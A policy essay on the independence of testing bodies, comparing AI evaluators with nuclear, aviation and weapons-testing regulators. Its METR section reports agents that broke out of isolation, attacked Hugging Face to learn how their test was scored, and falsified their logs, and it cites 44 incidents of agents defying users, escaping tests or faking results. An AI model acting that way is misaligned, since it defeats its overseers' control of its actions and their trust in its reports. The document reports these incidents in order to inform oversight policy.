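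This deals with the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, and it would be quicker than building a new laboratory. It does less to provide an outside check on the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would name the assessors. The NSA also sponsors the computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be checking the agency that pays for it. NIST would be a more independent sponsor. It has sponsored a cybersecurity FFRDC, run by MITRE, since 2014.

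Few of these centers have shown that they can test a frontier model as well as AISI does. The centers pay better than the civil service but, like AISI, can't match the developers' salaries.

### METR inside OpenAI

The most thorough outside investigation of a developer this year came from METR, a private group that no law had licensed. OpenAI invited METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

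OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, June 26 to July 13. The review therefore left out earlier incidents during training, a later attack on OpenAI's systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. It let METR publish only thirty direct extracts from the agents' written reasoning, though METR's private report to the company had used more than a hundred. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to run its analysis.

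About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored. Some had also learned to disguise their actions in the logs, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

METR could find this because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name. For weeks it had thought the label referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects.

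The report's findings matter less to this dispute than a footnote in which METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that during the investigation it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It added that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and nothing in the public record contradicts them. But outsiders can almost never observe this pressure on voluntary testers, and METR, which had no fee at stake, has described it in writing. A licensed auditor that needed next year's contract would feel more pressure and have less reason to admit it.

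OpenAI published its own account the same day, and METR had not seen it beforehand. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that the company had still not disclosed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the access and editorial freedom that American air crash investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied users, escaped tests or faked results. It now wants outsiders to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

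### Where outside testing held up

Outside testers did well when the company under test could not replace them and somebody competent repeated part of their work. Gujarat's reformed auditors met both conditions. Aerospace meets the first, and its sponsor employs engineers who can judge its advice. TÜV Rheinland met neither. METR had no fee at stake, but developers could stop inviting it. It got unusually good evidence because OpenAI wanted an outside account of a public embarrassment. A developer won't have that motive when nobody has noticed its problem yet.

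Congress could therefore keep private auditors and still drop the weakest part of the plan, letting developers choose their own. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the licensing office would assign the auditors and change them every year or two. This would cost developers no more than hiring their own. They would object that a new auditor needs months to learn their systems, and METR's mistake over "PHASEONE" suggests the objection has some merit.

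An experiment like Gujarat's could test whether assigning auditors makes the same difference in AI, but the sample would be small. If six developers qualified, the June draft would produce about 30 audits before it expired after three years, while the Gujarat experiment covered 473 plants. Rechecks would also be harder to interpret, because a tester can miss problems without being dishonest. AISI found ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards that OpenAI's own search had missed, and nobody concluded that OpenAI had been dishonest.

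Planted faults would avoid both difficulties. With the government's knowledge, a few people at a developer could switch off a filter in a test copy of a model, or remove a month of incident records, without telling the auditor. Because the people who planted the fault would know the right answer in advance, a dozen such trials could show whether auditors chosen by the developer miss more than auditors assigned by the government. Giving CAISI's own staff the same faults to find would show whether government testers are any better.

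## Should a testing body sit close to political power or apart from it?

Government testers work for politicians, who often have plans for the technology under test. CAISI officials now report informally to a White House office, and AISI is part of a ministry. Supporters of such arrangements argue that a finding is useless if the decision-maker never hears it. Testers close to a minister know which decisions are coming, can deliver results in time, and can ask for money while the subject has the minister's attention.

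Opponents of a close relationship reply that ministers sometimes dislike a finding and can easily silence a tester who works close to them, as the Commerce Department showed in the AD-X2 dispute. They would give a testing body its own budget, leaders whom the government can't dismiss at will, and a legal duty to publish its findings.

Congress has tried both arrangements. In 1974 it voted to separate two safety bodies from larger agencies with other aims. In 1983 it put a weapons-testing office inside the Pentagon but required the office to report to Congress as well.

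### The commission that promoted what it regulated

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to *History*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work. The law also protected the commissioners from the president, who could dismiss them during their five-year terms only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection did little to help the safety staff, because the pressure on them came from the commission itself.

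By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors so large that engineers could no longer be sure the containment building would hold if the core melted. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks, and there was very little experimental evidence that it worked. The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho, called LOFT, to provide that evidence. But according to an official history published by the NRC, the AEC diverted money from LOFT and other safety research to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, called the breeder "a priority national goal".

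In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small experiments to help design LOFT. They electrically heated a mock core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real plant to show that real cooling systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, so it cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict how an accident would unfold.

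The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and did not even tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it for Congress. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the commission announced interim rules for cooling systems before its task force had finished studying the problem. When news of the experiments got out, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attacked the rules as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts.

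Safety was only one reason for the breakup. A U.S. Senate committee (1974) reported that the bill aimed to consolidate the government's energy research and upgrade the regulation of nuclear power. President Ford signed the act on October 11, 1974, and the NRC began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The breeder and the national laboratories went to a new research agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

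The split changed funding most. The NRC got its own appropriation and research office, so safety studies no longer competed with the breeder reactor for the same budget. Appointments hardly changed, because the five new commissioners had the same terms and protection against dismissal as the old ones. The act also required the NRC to report abnormal events at nuclear plants to Congress every quarter and to tell the public about them.

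Some evidence suggests that the NRC's judgements differed from the AEC's. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary of a large study of reactor risks, begun under the AEC, after outside reviewers found that it understated the uncertainty. Two months later the NRC shut five plants because of an error in the calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, and the emergency cooling did better than the regulators' cautious calculations had predicted. The AEC could have had this result, which favoured the industry, years earlier.

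Other evidence suggests that publicity mattered more than separation. The AEC issued tougher cooling requirements in December 1973 after two years of public hearings, according to an official AEC history archived online by the advocacy group ICAAD. Separation also didn't remove old habits, since the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced how the NRC regulated.

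### Accident investigators leave the Transportation Department

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and its findings can embarrass the Federal Aviation Administration. From 1967 both belonged to the Transportation Department. The board was free to reach its own conclusions but relied on the department for money and administration.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The National Transportation Safety Board urged the FAA to require changes to the door. The FAA instead let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, send its own instructions to the airlines. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Sharing a department with the FAA had not given the board enough influence to make it require the changes.

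In December 1974 Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, which took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation the following April. Congress declared in the act that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was entirely separate from every other agency. The board now sends its budget request to Congress and the president at the same time, and no other official may review the copy for Congress first. Its members kept their five-year terms, but some now needed technical qualifications. The Transportation Secretary must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it.

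The board had already published its advice about the DC-10 door while it was inside the department, so it is hard to show that independence changed its findings. A later case suggests that independence also made it no easier to get the FAA to act. In 1988, after a fire in the hold of an American Airlines jet, the board recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo compartments of that type, but the FAA refused. In 1996 a fire in such a compartment brought down a ValuJet DC-9 in Florida, killing 110 people. The board named the FAA's failure to require the equipment as one of the causes, and the FAA then wrote the rule.

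Recipients have adopted more than 80 percent of the NTSB's recommendations by its own count, which is a good record for a body that cannot enforce them. But the figure may overstate its influence, since an agency that wants a high adoption rate can avoid recommending expensive changes. The requirement that recipients reply is probably more useful, because it creates a record of what they knew. In 1996 that record showed that the FAA had known about the danger.

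### A weapons tester inside the Pentagon

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam and an army anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had done badly in tests. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The armed services still run the tests, but the director approves their plans, watches the tests and judges whether a weapon works under realistic combat conditions, in the hands of typical military users.

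The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation answers to both the defence secretary and Congress. Under the original law, as summarised in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the Pentagon could not move a major weapon beyond low-rate production until the director's report had reached the secretary and the committees that control defence spending. Congress's copy had to have "precisely the same content" as the secretary's. These rules moved to another part of the code in 1989. Under the current U.S. Code, the director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the director can go to the secretary without anyone else's approval. The president may dismiss the director for any reason but must tell Congress why.

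The Sergeant York gun was an early argument for the office. In 1985 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled it after operational tests, when the army already had dozens. In its report for fiscal 2014, DOT&E wrote that operational testing kept finding significant problems that earlier testing had missed, as well as known problems that nobody had fixed. DOT&E has a budget to protect, which gives it a reason to make both claims, but the second is easy to check against the earlier test records.

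The military services complained that the Pentagon's operational testing office was slow. In 2015 Congress was considering bills to curb the office, and Inside Defense's *New GAO report refutes notion DOD weapons testers impede acquisition programs* noted frequent criticism that it was too intense and bureaucratic. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reported that the office had overseen 454 programmes between fiscal 2010 and 2014, and that the services' own officials could name only 42 with a significant dispute over testing. That count probably isn't too low, since it came from the services that were complaining. GAO found that the resulting increases in cost and time were limited.

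### The cut of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to drop any function that the law did not require. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that those functions were slowing the delivery of weapons to troops and estimated that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contracts for outside staff.

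Counts of the earlier staff differ. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO found 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defense official gave a lower figure of 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. The breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the cut:

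| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

On any of these counts the office lost well over half its civilians, and by January 2026 it had regained 15 posts.

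The office's list of weapon programmes to oversee fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cut doesn't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had ended or merged. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, lists the Army's new rifle among the programmes that lost oversight. The failure of an earlier Army rifle was one reason for creating the office.

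The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes each, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that weapons with unrecorded shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order had stopped the work of the contractor that kept the archive. The office lost its senior civilian deputies too, who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to GAO's report as quoted by Senator Warren's office. People who favour closeness can fairly cite this loss, since an office inside a hierarchy needs rank to be heard.

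The office still issued its annual report in March 2026, signed by acting director Carroll Quade. But by the end of July, the annual reports were gone from its public website. Amy Henninger, who now directs the office, ordered their removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which summarises a Bloomberg article. Readers now need a military access card to see them.

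An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the Pentagon's public weapons testing reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Software can find patterns across many documents that are harmless individually, but the argument is weak for the old reports because anyone who wanted copies had years to make them. The files were still available on the Pentagon's site on August 17, when POGO posted links to them. Keeping future reports off the internet would offer more protection, but it would also keep more information from voters.

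### Dismissing the heads of independent agencies

Four days before Hegseth's memo, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on the NRC. It directed the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and rewrite its regulations. It also called for staff cuts in some areas and for reducing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the minimum the law requires. The committee's warnings about a core meltdown had prompted the AEC to study the problem in 1966. During a later lapse in government funding, the NRC stopped its normal work but continued tasks the order had set, according to a notice on the web page for Wellock and Boyle's history.

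A companion order signed the same day let the Energy Department approve test reactors outside its own laboratories, with the goal of having at least three running by July 4, 2026. The department therefore both promotes nuclear power and judges the safety of some reactors, as the AEC did.

In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029, without giving a cause. A month earlier he had removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman. The laws governing both bodies allowed dismissal only for cause, and Hanson said his dismissal was contrary to law.

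On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in a similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them. The ruling overturned a 1935 decision that had protected the FTC and, by extension, dozens of other commissions. The dissenters objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating such agencies since 1887.

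The judgment covers only the FTC, and on the same day the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing the Fed's distinct history. But the Court described executive power broadly, as carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties by issuing rules, deciding cases or suing. The NRC licenses reactors and fines their operators, so its commissioners have almost certainly lost their protection. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, report that critics expect the ruling to be used against the NRC.

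The NTSB has a better argument, because it mostly investigates and recommends. But it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and a court might count that as executive power.

An AI testing agency that could force developers to hand over models would be acting against private parties, so the president could now probably dismiss its leaders at will. One that tested only what companies chose to submit would have a better claim to protection from dismissal but could not compel access. A body that serves Congress would avoid this problem. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the majority as accepting that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. GAO serves Congress in this way, as OTA did until its abolition.

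### Which protections held

Fixed terms failed to protect testing bodies. The president ignored them in 2025, and the Supreme Court then removed most of their legal force. Even before that, they protected officials only from the president, so they were no help at the AEC, where the commissioners themselves wanted the awkward results kept quiet. The director of the weapons testing office never had a fixed term. The office was under an acting director in 2025, so Hegseth changed its leadership by appointing another, without having to dismiss a permanent director.

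Duties to publish were more reliable, but only as far as the law spelled them out. The weapons tester lost most of its staff but still issued its 2025 report, because the law requires one every year. In 2021 the Pentagon began restricting some information in these reports without classifying them. The next year Congress required a version without such restrictions, and the lawmakers now accuse the Pentagon of breaking that requirement. The passage they quote says the report must go to Congress but does not mention a website. Defense News describes a legal duty to publish the reports online, so the two sides may end up arguing about the wording.

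Answering to Congress as well as the defense secretary has also helped the Pentagon's testing office, though slowly. The Senate's armed services committee asked GAO to review the cut. In December 2025, nearly seven months after Hegseth's order, Congress passed a law requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the office, and barring the Pentagon from shrinking seven testing programmes before October 2027 unless it first gives Congress a plan. By August 2026 the office was still far smaller than before. The two members who wrote to Hegseth about it, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both belonged to the minority party, and Congress reliably protects a testing body only when the majority wants to.

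The wording of the law mattered more than how close a testing body sat to political power. Hegseth's memo and the order on the NRC both cut work back to what the statutes required, so the work Congress had written into law mostly survived, while work that had grown up by custom did not. A law can stop a weapon from going into full production until a test report exists, though it can't make a secretary read the report. GAO has accordingly asked whether Congress should require oversight of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes. In February 2026 the Pentagon's testing office oversaw 15 of roughly 110, and staff told GAO that the services might use the fast track to avoid realistic testing.

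### Three comparisons that could settle it

GAO could roughly test the value of independent oversight by pairing weapons that the Pentagon's testing office chose to stop overseeing with similar ones still on its list, then comparing the rates of defects that troops discover after delivery. The office presumably dropped the programmes it considered safest, so a higher defect rate among them would be strong evidence for independent oversight. An equal rate would support Hegseth's claim that some of the work was redundant.

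Nuclear power is a more direct comparison. Executive Order 14300 gives reactor designs that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already tested a faster route through the NRC. The NRC could publish the safety problems it finds in those designs that the earlier reviewers missed. If it finds many, the case for the 1974 split between promoting and regulating nuclear power remains strong, but if it finds hardly any, a department that promotes a technology may also be able to check it, provided the NRC's reviewers had time to look properly.

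Evidence is missing on what CAISI gains from being close to the White House. The center could log each finding it sends there, with the date and the decision it bore on, and publish the log a year or two later. If the log showed that officials had delayed a model or demanded a fix because of findings the public never saw, that would be a good argument for closeness. If the findings had changed no decisions and had also stayed secret, the center would have given up informing the public without gaining any influence.
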